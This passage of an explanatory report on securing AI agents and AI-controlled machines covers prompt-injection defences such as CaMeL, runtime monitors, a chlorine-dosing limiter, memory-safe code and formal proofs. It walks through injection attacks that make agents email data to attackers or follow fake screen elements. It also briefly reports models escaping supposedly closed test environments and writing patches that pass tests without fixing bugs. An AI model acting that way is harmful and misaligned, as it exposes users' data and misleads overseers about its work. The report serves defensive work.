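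These results probably understate the value of the policies. An attacker who knew that the agent used CaMeL would try to supply false data, which the policies guard against. Sixteen tasks are also too few to measure the policies' downside precisely.

One attack that succeeded with the checks turned off shows how a plan can undo the separation. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a loop that could call every tool, so whoever wrote the file could use any of them.

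Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, whose interpreter has machine-checked security proofs. Its plans can mark certain untrusted values as acceptable, but only before the agent has read any outside data. With GPT-5.2, it completed its task in 36 of 48 attempts. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay the bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking where data came from can't help much here, because the user has asked the agent to trust the file.

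The team also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a longer text made the value count as trusted. Such a bug in the interpreter is serious because the design relies on the interpreter to contain mistakes by either model.

Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL also assumes the user's own request is honest. It would not stop an intruder who gives an agent orders from a legitimate user's computer, as the Binance thieves may have done.

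### Agents that pass work to other agents

Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents, and protecting each one with CaMeL does not protect the whole group. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

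The database agent and the coordinating agent followed their plans. But the coordinating agent copied the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and wrote a plan that also emailed the data to the attacker.

The team's remedy splits each request one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of data values. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains or depends on a tool's output. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the remedy.

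The models behind these averages differed widely. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The remedy lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

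Whether CaMeL is worth using with the newest models depends on what the agent can do. It would reduce completed work by about 14 points to prevent attacks that rarely succeed in the benchmark. However, the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale tests in which people who adapted their attacks had some success against every leading model they tried. The newer models' resistance may be enough for an agent that drafts replies to customers, but an agent that can approve payments needs a limit that does not depend on that resistance.

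### Plans for screens, and checks before the plan runs

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. CaMeL suits these agents poorly because the privileged model must write its whole plan without seeing the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the model write branches in advance for many possible situations. The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo. Agents built this way kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

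An attacker cannot add a branch to a fixed plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues hid a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plans usually included a step for closing cookie notices, because most websites show them. The agent clicked the fake notice and went to the attacker's site. Checking the screen against the web page's code did not reliably prevent this, because the attacker had written that part of the code. A robot with a fixed plan would have the same problem if its camera picked up a misleading printed sign.

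CaMeL also checks its policies only when the agent is about to use a tool, so an agent may complete nine steps before a policy blocks the tenth. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole plan before the agent does anything. It converts the plan into a diagram of every path the plan could take, and a program called a model checker looks for a path that breaks a rule. One rule requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan lacks that step, the privileged model receives a description of the faulty path and can write a new plan. The method simplifies loops, so it rejects some safe plans, but for work with physical consequences, rejecting a plan early is usually better than abandoning it halfway.

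### Checking an AI's commands to a machine

CaMeL controls whether an agent may take an action, but for a machine the danger often lies in the amount or timing. A chlorine pump, for example, has to run, but it must run at a safe rate. The check also has to keep up with the machine, but Tallam and Miller estimate that an agent using CaMeL could take more than ten seconds to process ten emails.

Control engineers developed a suitable design, the Simplex architecture, for complex controllers that they could not prove safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how the complex controller, which may be a neural network or even a human pilot, runs alongside a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. A monitor selects which of the two controllers' commands reaches the machine.

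Let s be the machine's current state, such as its position and speed. Let u be the AI's command, and F(s, u) the state that the machine will be in one control cycle later. Let R be the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the machine safe from then on. The rule is

apply u if F(s, u) is in R; otherwise apply the backup controller's command

Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs v² / (2a) = 4 / 4 = 1 metre to stop. The monitor runs ten times a second, so the robot covers 0.2 metres between checks. At 1.3 metres from the wall, the AI commands the robot to keep going. This would bring it to 1.1 metres, where the backup could still stop it, so the monitor allows the command. At the next check, the same command would bring the robot to 0.9 metres, which is too close,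 so the backup applies the brakes instead. The robot stops 10 centimetres from the wall.

A monitor that checked only for collisions would have allowed the command, because at 0.9 metres the robot would not yet have hit anything, but a collision would then have been unavoidable. With the Simplex rule, a robot that starts in R stays there, because either the AI's command keeps it in R or the backup does. This is true regardless of how good the AI is or who controls it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority.

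The argument depends on the monitor having the true state and a sound prediction. If the floor is wet and the brakes are half as effective, the robot needs 2 metres to stop, and a monitor that assumes 1 metre will act too late. Engineers therefore must calculate R for the worst conditions they expect, which makes the robot slower on a dry floor.

The backup controller is traditionally simple because engineers have to prove in advance that it is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In designs of this type, the computer repeatedly calculates where the backup would take the machine, and the machine can always follow the last path that passed the check. The backup can therefore be a neural network too. In a study of groups of F-16 aircraft, the design prevented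 collisions even though the neural controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

In the traditional design, the backup keeps control for good once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) instead returns control to the neural network when it is safe, and retrains the network during operation. The paper applies this approach to a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. The approach makes sense when the network has made an ordinary error. If an attacker caused the switch, however, returning control gives the attacker another attempt, and retraining on falsified sensor readings could poison the network. A machine at risk of attack should probably wait for an engineer before returning control.

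### The chlorine limiter

The water plant can use a simpler version of this design. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 500 cubic metres of water flow through the plant each hour, and the usual dose is 1.0 milligram of chlorine per litre (mg/L). A separate limiter accepts doses from 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L. An attacker hijacks the model and makes it output a dose of 20 mg/L.

Without the limiter, the pump would add 10 kilograms of chlorine an hour instead of half a kilogram. If the water enters a well-mixed tank of 1,000 cubic metres, the chlorine level would pass 2.0 mg/L in about six and a half minutes and reach about 8.5 mg/L within an hour, ignoring chlorine lost in reactions. An operator who checks the readings once an hour would be too late, but the limiter stops the command before the pump receives it.

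The limiter could reduce the dose to 2.0 mg/L, but that would let the attacker keep the dose at the permitted maximum for as long as the attack lasted. It should instead reject the number, use the dose from the plant's conventional control program and sound an alarm. It should also ignore the model until someone has investigated, because an attacker whose first command fails will try a less obvious one.

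A patient attacker would stay inside the range from the beginning. Suppose heavy rain washes plant matter into the river, which uses up 0.8 mg/L of chlorine before any is left to kill germs. A dose of 0.5 mg/L would then leave the water unprotected, but the limiter would accept it without raising an alarm. A constant dose of 2.0 mg/L would do less harm, but it would waste 12 kilograms of chlorine a day and might bring complaints about the taste.

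The utility could narrow the range to between 0.9 and 1.5 mg/L, but this would leave the AI less room to save chlorine or respond to unusual water. It could instead make the limits depend on conditions, as the Simplex design does. If a sensor finds too little chlorine in the treated water, the conventional program raises the dose regardless of the model's output. This closes most of the remaining gap if the attacker cannot falsify that sensor's readings.

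A shared sensor can defeat the limiter completely. The controller works out the pump's rate by multiplying the dose by the flow:

2.0 grams per cubic metre × 500 cubic metres an hour = 1,000 grams an hour

An attacker can defeat the limiter through the flow meter if the model, limiter and controller all use the same one. If the real flow is 500 cubic metres an hour, the attacker could make the meter report 5,000. The model outputs a dose of 2.0 mg/L, which the limiter accepts. Because 1 mg/L equals 1 gram per cubic metre, the controller then orders 10,000 grams an hour. At the real flow, the water receives 20 mg/L, the dose that the limiter should have prevented.

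A second flow meter on separate wiring would reveal the false reading. The utility could also install a pump that cannot deliver more than 1,200 grams an hour. This would limit the dose to 2.4 mg/L at the normal flow, whatever rate the computers set. At night, when the flow might fall to 200 cubic metres an hour, the pump could deliver 6 mg/L, so the utility would still need the second meter.

The limiter also fails if it runs on the same computer as the model. An intruder who gains administrator access to that computer, perhaps through a flaw in the inference server or an attack on the graphics card's memory, can change the upper limit from 2.0 to 20 or send commands straight to the pump. The limiter should therefore run on its own small controller, which accepts a single number from the AI and has the only connection to the pump. The panda board in openpilot is a similar arrangement.

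Even a separate controller is vulnerable if someone can reprogram it over the network, as the TRITON attackers did. The utility could require an engineer to turn a physical key on the limiter before anyone can change its program.

### Enforcing and testing isolation

Isolating a component means preventing it from reaching anything it does not need, so that an attacker who takes it over gains as little as possible. Telling a model that it is in a closed environment does not isolate it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had left supposedly simulated environments connected to the internet.

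Something outside the component has to enforce the isolation. A firewall can block every connection not on a short list, and a one-way gateway physically allows data to leave a plant but not enter it. Engineers should then test the isolation from the inside. They can log in to the AI component's computer with the component's permissions and try to open an outside website, reach a pump and read another program's files. Every attempt should fail and trigger an alarm. They have to repeat the test after each change to the network, since a new maintenance connection can undo the isolation without affecting the component's normal work.

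Logs need to be isolated from AI agents too. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and has permission to change files across a company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. If the agent had no write access to the logs, it could not alter them, however the employee worded the request.

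### The 2026 guidance on agentic AI

The guidance containing this example comes from agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. It covers AI agents built on language models, so a chlorine-dosing model trained only on sensor readings would fall mainly under the agencies' earlier principles for operational technology.

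Its main advice is never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In another invented example, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The records show a trusted agent at work, so nobody notices for some time. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions misuses a program that has many.

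The agencies recommend starting an agent with little access and extending it gradually as the evidence allows. Each agent should have its own identity, with temporary credentials for important actions, and the organisation should be able to return to an earlier version that worked. A person should approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting important records. The system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this itself could avoid the check.

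The guidance lists well over fifty measures but gives little indication of which matter most. Some, such as prompt-injection filters and a second agent that checks the first agent's tasks, depend on learned models and share their weaknesses. Limits on permissions and write-protected logs work no matter how persuasive the attacker's text is, so a company with little time should start with those.

The advice that an agent should stop and consult a person when uncertain has a similar weakness, because an agent following an injected instruction may not be uncertain. The rule works better if the software around the agent makes it stop and consult a person before specified actions, such as any payment to a new account.

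The restriction to low-risk tasks is also stricter than current practice, since agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to the guidance. An organisation that gives agents higher-risk tasks can still rank actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, as the agencies suggest. At a water utility, an agent might handle work orders with only occasional review, because a deleted order can be restored from a backup. A chemical dose needs a check before the pump acts on it, because the utility cannot recall water that has already reached people's taps.

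## Removing software faults before release

The chlorine limiter and CaMeL's interpreter can contain a hijacked model only if their own code and the drivers and operating system under them work correctly. Testers can look for mistakes in that code one at a time, but a design decision can sometimes remove a whole type of mistake. The safetensors format did this by leaving out the instructions that make pickle files dangerous. The largest opportunity of this kind is to remove memory errors, which account for about 70% of vulnerabilities according to the industry norm that Google (2024) quotes.

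### Buffer overflows and use-after-free errors

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program reserves for some data. For example, an image decoder might reserve 1,000 bytes for a row of pixels because the file's header gives that width, but the file might contain 1,200 bytes for the row. If the decoder copies them all, the last 200 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which is called a buffer overflow. An attacker who made the file can choose those 200 bytes, and can redirect the program if they overwrite the address of the code to run next. vLLM's JPEG 2000 decoder and NVIDIA's graphics driver both had buffer overflows.

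In a use-after-free error, one part of a program releases a piece of memory but keeps its address. Another part then receives the same memory for new data, such as a request from an unknown user. When the first part uses the old address, it reads or changes the wrong data, and an attacker who controls the new data can often exploit this.

C and C++ permit both errors because a pointer, their basic way of referring to data, is only an address. It doesn't record how big the buffer is or whether the program has released it. Programmers have to check these things themselves, and may skip the checks for speed. Java does the checks automatically, but it relies on a background process to find unused memory, and the resulting pauses are awkward in a driver or a controller that has to respond within milliseconds.

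Rust, a newer language, gives every piece of data one owner and releases the memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but the compiler (the tool that turns source code into machine code) rejects any program in which a borrowed reference could outlast the owner. This rules out use-after-free errors before the program runs. To prevent overflows, Rust stores each buffer's length and checks positions against it, so a decoder that tries to write byte 1,001 into a 1,000-byte buffer stops. The overflow no longer lets an attacker run code, but the attacker can still crash the decoder, so a machine that depends on it still needs a fallback.

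Some code has to break these rules, for instance to access hardware directly. Programmers put it in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the compiler allows a few extra operations and reviewers know to check more carefully.

### Google's results with Android

Around 2019, Android's developers began writing new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share first fell below 20% in 2025.

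Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) reports that the number of memory errors fell from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, so their share did not fall only because other flaws became more common. Safe languages do not prevent flaws such as missing permission checks. Together, the shares and counts imply roughly 70 flaws unrelated to memory in 2019 and 114 in 2024.

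It seems odd that the number fell when most of the code was still unsafe. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. If flaws last L years on average, the fraction left after t years is

e^(−t/L)

With the average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years that Google used in its simulation, five-year-old code retains e^(−2), or about 14%, of its original flaws, 7.4 times fewer than new code. A wider study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which give a factor of 3.4. So once a team stops adding unsafe code, the total number of flaws falls even if nobody rewrites the old code.

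This depends on somebody looking for the flaws and on the fixes reaching the product. A robot whose maker has stopped sending updates keeps every flaw it shipped with. The decay may also be slower in AI software. If it follows the same curve, Liu and colleagues' median of 56.2 months before disclosure would leave nearly half of the flaws in place after five years. Better search tools can also turn up many old flaws at once. Android's updates for November 2026 alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities of all kinds (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), so the 2025 share may not be a good guide to 2026.

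Vander Stoep also compares the languages. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The comparison favors Rust somewhat because its code is younger and people have had less time to attack it, and a rate based on one case is very uncertain. Still, at the old rate those 5 million lines would have contained about 5,000 memory vulnerabilities, and undiscovered flaws are unlikely to close a gap that large.

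The one case was an overflow in unsafe Rust code in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder, which Google caught before release. Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable anyway, because it puts inaccessible memory around large buffers, and the program crashes if it tries to read or write there. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks.

Vander Stoep reports that Rust saved time as well. Changes to Rust code spent about 25% less time in review than changes to C++, and developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but it didn't assign the languages at random, so easier projects may explain part of the difference.

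### How much of the AI stack is still in C and C++

More than half of critical open-source projects are written in memory-unsafe languages, according to an FBI and CISA report that Cybersecurity Dive cites. The software that runs AI models is often written in these languages too.

| Part | Main languages |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel | C, with a little Rust |
| Graphics drivers | C and C++ |
| PyTorch | Python for the user, C++ and CUDA (NVIDIA's extension of C++) for the calculations |
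| OpenCV and FFmpeg, which decode images and video | C++ and C |
| llama.cpp, which loads GGUF model files | C and C++ |
| The safetensors loader | Rust |

A model's developer may write only Python and never notice the C++ or CUDA code beneath it. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that PyTorch's Python layer is meant to guarantee the shape of a tensor (an array of numbers), and the C++ or CUDA layer may calculate memory addresses on the assumption that the shape has already been checked.

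Makers are unlikely to rewrite all of this code, and Google's experience suggests they don't have to. The "Rule of 2" from Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, can help them decide where to start. It lets a piece of code have at most two of three properties: it handles untrusted input, it is written in an unsafe language, and it runs with high privileges. A C decoder that opens untrusted images inside an inference server can easily have all three. Chromium has replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON and web fonts with Rust versions. The maker of an AI component could do the same for its image decoder and model-file loader, or run them in a sandbox. Drivers will take longer, although Android's Linux kernel now includes its first production driver in Rust, and Google is working with the chip designer Arm and the consultancy Collabora on one for graphics processors.

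### Fuzzing and AI-assisted bug finding

For the C and C++ code that remains, developers have relied heavily on fuzzing. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on generated or altered inputs and detects crashes. It is good at finding memory errors, but it can't try every input, since even a 20-byte input has about 10^48 possible values. It also misses errors that cause no visible failure.

Language models can look for bugs by reading the code. Google uses both language models and fuzzing on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports that over six months, Google's AI system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and its fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap. The true overlap is probably higher, because the comparison tends to miss shared finds. Separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 found an overlap of roughly 60%. Even at that rate,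 a team that dropped either method would miss bugs.

Yang and colleagues built Phoenix, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to find bugs in PyTorch by tracing how the properties of a table of numbers pass between Python, C++ and CUDA code. It raised 36 alarms, and the team judged 31 of them to be real bugs. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 and accepted 20 of the team's repairs. Two fuzzers that use language models found 20 bugs between them, only one of which Phoenix also found. Two conventional code scanners raised 390 alarms and found one real bug.

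One of the faults Phoenix found in PyTorch was a missing pair of brackets. When several graphics processors work together, they exchange signals through a shared area of memory, and PyTorch checks that each channel number falls within that area. The limit should be the area's size divided by (4 bytes × the number of processors). Without the brackets, PyTorch divided the size by 4 and then multiplied by the number of processors. For a 2,048-byte area and eight processors, the correct limit is 64 channels, but the faulty check would have allowed 4,096. A fuzzer could have detected the fault only on a machine with several graphics processors in the right configuration.

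Many of these bugs are not vulnerabilities, and some only cause wrong results. Another of the 31 could make PyTorch read data from the wrong part of a batch during training without crashing.

Logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own intended rules without crashing, are harder for automatic tools to find. The security company Trail of Bits lists one in vLLM, where a negative number of video frames switches off the limit on how many frames the server will process. Rust would not have prevented it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

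Finding bugs now takes much less effort than dealing with them. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and judged 90.8% to be real, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. A maker that runs the same kind of search before release can hold the product back until it has fixed what it finds, but after release attackers can run the search too.

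A maker also cannot safely leave the repairs to the model. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. The vulnerabilities were deliberately complex, and both companies have released stronger models since. Still, some patches passed the tests without fixing the cause, which is a good reason to have an engineer read each one.

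### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Formal verification can show that a particular kind of bug is absent, whereas searching for bugs cannot show that none remain. An engineer writes a specification, which states mathematically what the program must do or never do, and a model of the machine that runs the program. A proof then derives the specification from the program and the machine model, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each logical step. The result covers every input that the specification allows, including those nobody thought to test.

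The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose proof was finished in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. Few companies could afford to verify software at that rate, about 435 lines of code per person-year.

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that if a model writes nonsense, the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

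The team started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Each test feeds arbitrary data into a library through one entry point. The team turned "this test should not crash" into a formal statement, and Claude proved it for 239 entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code).

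The guarantee applies to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, running on models of Linux and a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. Each program must also contain all its library code in one file, whereas most programs load shared libraries at startup. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) notes that the proofs also don't cover malfunctioning hardware. The proofs totalled about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

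Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including an overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof covers only the repaired version, so a manufacturer that ships the old version gets no benefit from the proof. The count of 123 libraries includes only successful proofs, and Anthropic is publishing specifications for other targets that it could not prove.

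The twenty person-years spent on seL4 aren't directly comparable to the few weeks spent on the new proofs, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification describes, while most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't fail in certain ways. A library could meet that weaker standard and still return the wrong answer every time. Ruling out memory errors in existing C code is still very valuable, because it gives much of Rust's benefit without rewriting the code.

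AI has also helped to prove more demanding properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the unmodified machine code of the library behind the messaging app Signal, compiled for the 64-bit Arm processors common in phones and embedded devices. They proved, among other things, that the library authenticates users and that stealing current keys doesn't expose earlier messages.

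| Project | What the proof shows | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel's C code follows a full specification of its behaviour | 200,000 lines |
| 123 libraries | 239 test programs never crash on inputs under 64 MB | About 180 million lines |
| Signal's library | The machine code has specific security properties | About 6.5 million lines |

Nobody has to read those millions of lines, but people do have to trust the specification and the machine model. For Signal, these came to about 26,000 lines, and a mistake there could make a valid proof worthless. If the specification for the chlorine limiter only required it never to pass on a dose above 2.0 mg/L, a limiter that always outputs zero would meet it and leave the water undisinfected. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) therefore describe specification and modelling as the new bottleneck. They work for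 a company that sells such expertise, but the limiter example supports their view.

A proof also depends on its model of the machine. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a complete program on x86, the processor family used in most PCs and servers. The proof holds only for one specific processor, and only if nothing outside the program interferes with it. A Rowhammer attack violates the second condition by flipping bits in a verified program's memory. The proof is still valid, but it no longer describes the actual machine.

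### Proofs about neural networks

All of these projects concern ordinary code. A verified inference server would multiply a model's weights exactly as the file specifies, but the model could still classify a cracked bottle as sound. Proving that the model finds every crack would require defining a crack in terms of pixels, and a developer who had such a definition would have little need for a learned model.

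Engineers can at least specify that small changes to an input don't change the answer. This is easy to prove for the linear model in the bottling plant. The absolute values of its 10,000 weights add up to 100, so changing each pixel by at most 0.03 can shift the score by at most 3. If a bottle scores 3.5, no attack within that limit can bring its score down to zero, so the arm still removes it.

Neural networks are harder to verify. A verification tool can calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, one layer at a time, but these ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two units copy the same input, which is between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. Better tools track the formulas that connect the units. However, the usual type of unit outputs zero whenever its total is negative,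 so the formulas depend on which units are active. With 300 such units, there are up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations of active and inactive units, so the tool has to rule out huge numbers of them at once.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved safety properties of 300-unit neural networks designed for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. For example, they proved that most of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. This was possible because the networks had only five inputs, each with a plain physical meaning.

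Later tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights. The proofs usually cover tiny changes to one picture at a time, and they work best on networks trained to be easy to verify, which are often less accurate. A method called randomised smoothing works on larger classifiers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the classifier's most common answer. Its guarantee is statistical, and certifying a single image can take tens of thousands of runs, far too many for a car's camera. No one can yet produce useful proofs of this kind for large language models, which have billions of weights, and no one has formally defined "ignores injected instructions" so that it could be proved.

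A proof that a model's answer stays the same covers only the input changes it specifies. A proof that allows each pixel to change by up to three brightness steps doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by much more. The model's answer may also have been wrong before any change.

Proving properties of the code that receives a model's output is often more practical than proving properties of the model itself. For example, an engineer can prove that a chlorine limiter always passes on a dose between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/L, whatever number the model produces. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it still holds if the model is retrained or an attacker replaces it.

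## What it takes to add security after release

A proof covers only the properties someone specified, and testing finds only some mistakes, so even a carefully built product will need changes after release. The NCSC's 2023 guidelines assume that early investment avoids costly redesigns later. How well that assumption holds depends on which part has to change and which changes the maker allowed for in the design.

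### What an update can change

A maker with a working update channel can replace a faulty image decoder, put a filter around the model or send new weights. Google's experience with Android suggests that a team can make an old product much safer by changing only how it writes new code. Other weaknesses are in parts that a software update can't replace.

| Weakness found after release | Late remedy | What can get in the way |
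|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the inference server or a library | New version of the code | No update channel, or too little storage |
| No check on the model's output | New limits in the code around the model | An intruder on the same computer can remove them |
| Backdoor in the weights | Older or retrained weights | No clean version on file, and the cost of retesting |
| Memory without error correction | Usually a new circuit board | Cost, and access to the machine |
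| No secure boot | Usually a new processor or board | The same |
| No update channel | A technician's visit or a recall | The maker may not know who owns the device |
| Controller open to the internet | A firewall or a different network | Only the operator can do it |
| Safety function that shares a program with the model | Separating the two | A new safety assessment |

Some of the hardware problems can be partly fixed. For example, a water utility can add a separate limiter between an old controller and its pump, but a small drone may have no room for another circuit board.

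Safety certification slows even easy software changes. An assessor approves a particular design, and after a change the maker may have to show that the approval still holds. If a robot's emergency stop and its AI model are in the same program, the maker may have to do this for every new set of weights. If the stop runs on its own controller, the maker can usually update the model without changing the stop. Separating the two costs much less during design than after the robot is built.

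### How secure boot works

*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that an attacker who compromises any one of the hardware components under an AI system could change the model's weights. Secure boot makes such tampering harder because the device starts only software that its maker has signed.

1. When the device is switched on, the processor runs a small program from read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite.
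2. This program reads the next piece of software, the bootloader, along with its signature and the maker's public key. It compares the key's fingerprint with one that the maker burned into the chip's fuses at the factory.
3. If the fingerprints match, the program uses the key to check the bootloader's signature. It starts the bootloader only if the signature is valid.
4. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way. The operating system then checks the inference server, the control program and the model's files.

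If a check fails, the device starts a recovery program or stays off, so the machine around it has to be safe without it.

In secure boot, each check relies on the program that ran before it. An update can add a signature check to an old device's operating system, but an intruder with administrator access can remove it. A device whose startup lacks a trustworthy first step therefore usually can't gain secure boot through an update. Some processors support secure boot but ship with it switched off. Manufacturers may be able to turn it on remotely by burning fuses in the processor, but a mistake can permanently stop the device from starting.

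Secure boot runs only at start-up, so it won't detect a bit that a Rowhammer attack flips a week later. It also allows flawed software to run if the maker has signed it. If a robot maker had signed a version of vLLM with the overflow in its image decoder, the robot would still have started it.

### Signed updates and protection against rollback

Updates need a similar chain of checks. A typical design works like this:

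1. The maker lists the product, the version number and the fingerprint of every file in the update, then signs the list with a private key.
2. The device checks the signature, the product, the version number and the files.
3. It writes the new version to a second storage area while the old version keeps running from the first.
4. When the machine is in a safe state, such as a parked car, the device restarts from the second area and tests itself.
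5. If the test fails, the device returns to the old version. If the test succeeds, it raises its record of the lowest version it will accept.

The record in the last step prevents a rollback attack. Suppose version 7 of a robot's software has a Bluetooth flaw and version 8 fixes it. Version 7 still has a valid signature, so without the record an intruder could reinstall it and use the flaw. The device has to store the record where an intruder can't lower it. One way is to burn a fuse each time the record goes up. A chip with 32 fuses for this purpose can raise the record only 32 times, so the maker should save them for security fixes.

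Rollback protection can block the most reliable fix for a backdoored model, which is to restore weights from before the poisoning. The device would reject those weights as out of date. The maker can sign the old weights again under a new version number, so that version 10 contains the weights from version 6. The model and the code should also have separate version numbers, because otherwise restoring an old model could bring back an old bug in the inference server.

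All of this takes storage space. A device that keeps two copies of a 10-gigabyte model needs 20 gigabytes for them, and the maker has to pay for that storage before selling any devices.

### Do late fixes cost 100 times more?

The best-known figure in this debate comes from a curve that the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981, on which late fixes in large projects cost up to 100 times more than early ones. His curve for small projects was flatter. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every later citation of the effect to Boehm's book or his related work. Boehm's data came from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s, and the individual data points are not available. A later report on NASA projects listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book was based on real project data, and four of the others used fictitious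 examples.

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. They estimated the time per fix by dividing the time a team spent on a review or test by the number of defects it removed. The table gives the median times in minutes.

| Origin of the mistake | Fixed at the first review | Fixed in integration testing | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
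| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

None of these increases was statistically significant in the team's tests. The only significant increase was for mistakes made in planning, which took 8 minutes to fix at the requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing.

The medians don't show the slowest fixes. The spread of the data implies that the slowest quarter of requirements mistakes fixed in system testing took at least 108 minutes. Nine in ten of those fixed at the requirements review took 42 minutes or less. Because the times vary so much, the statistical tests could miss a moderate increase, but they would be very unlikely to miss a hundredfold one.

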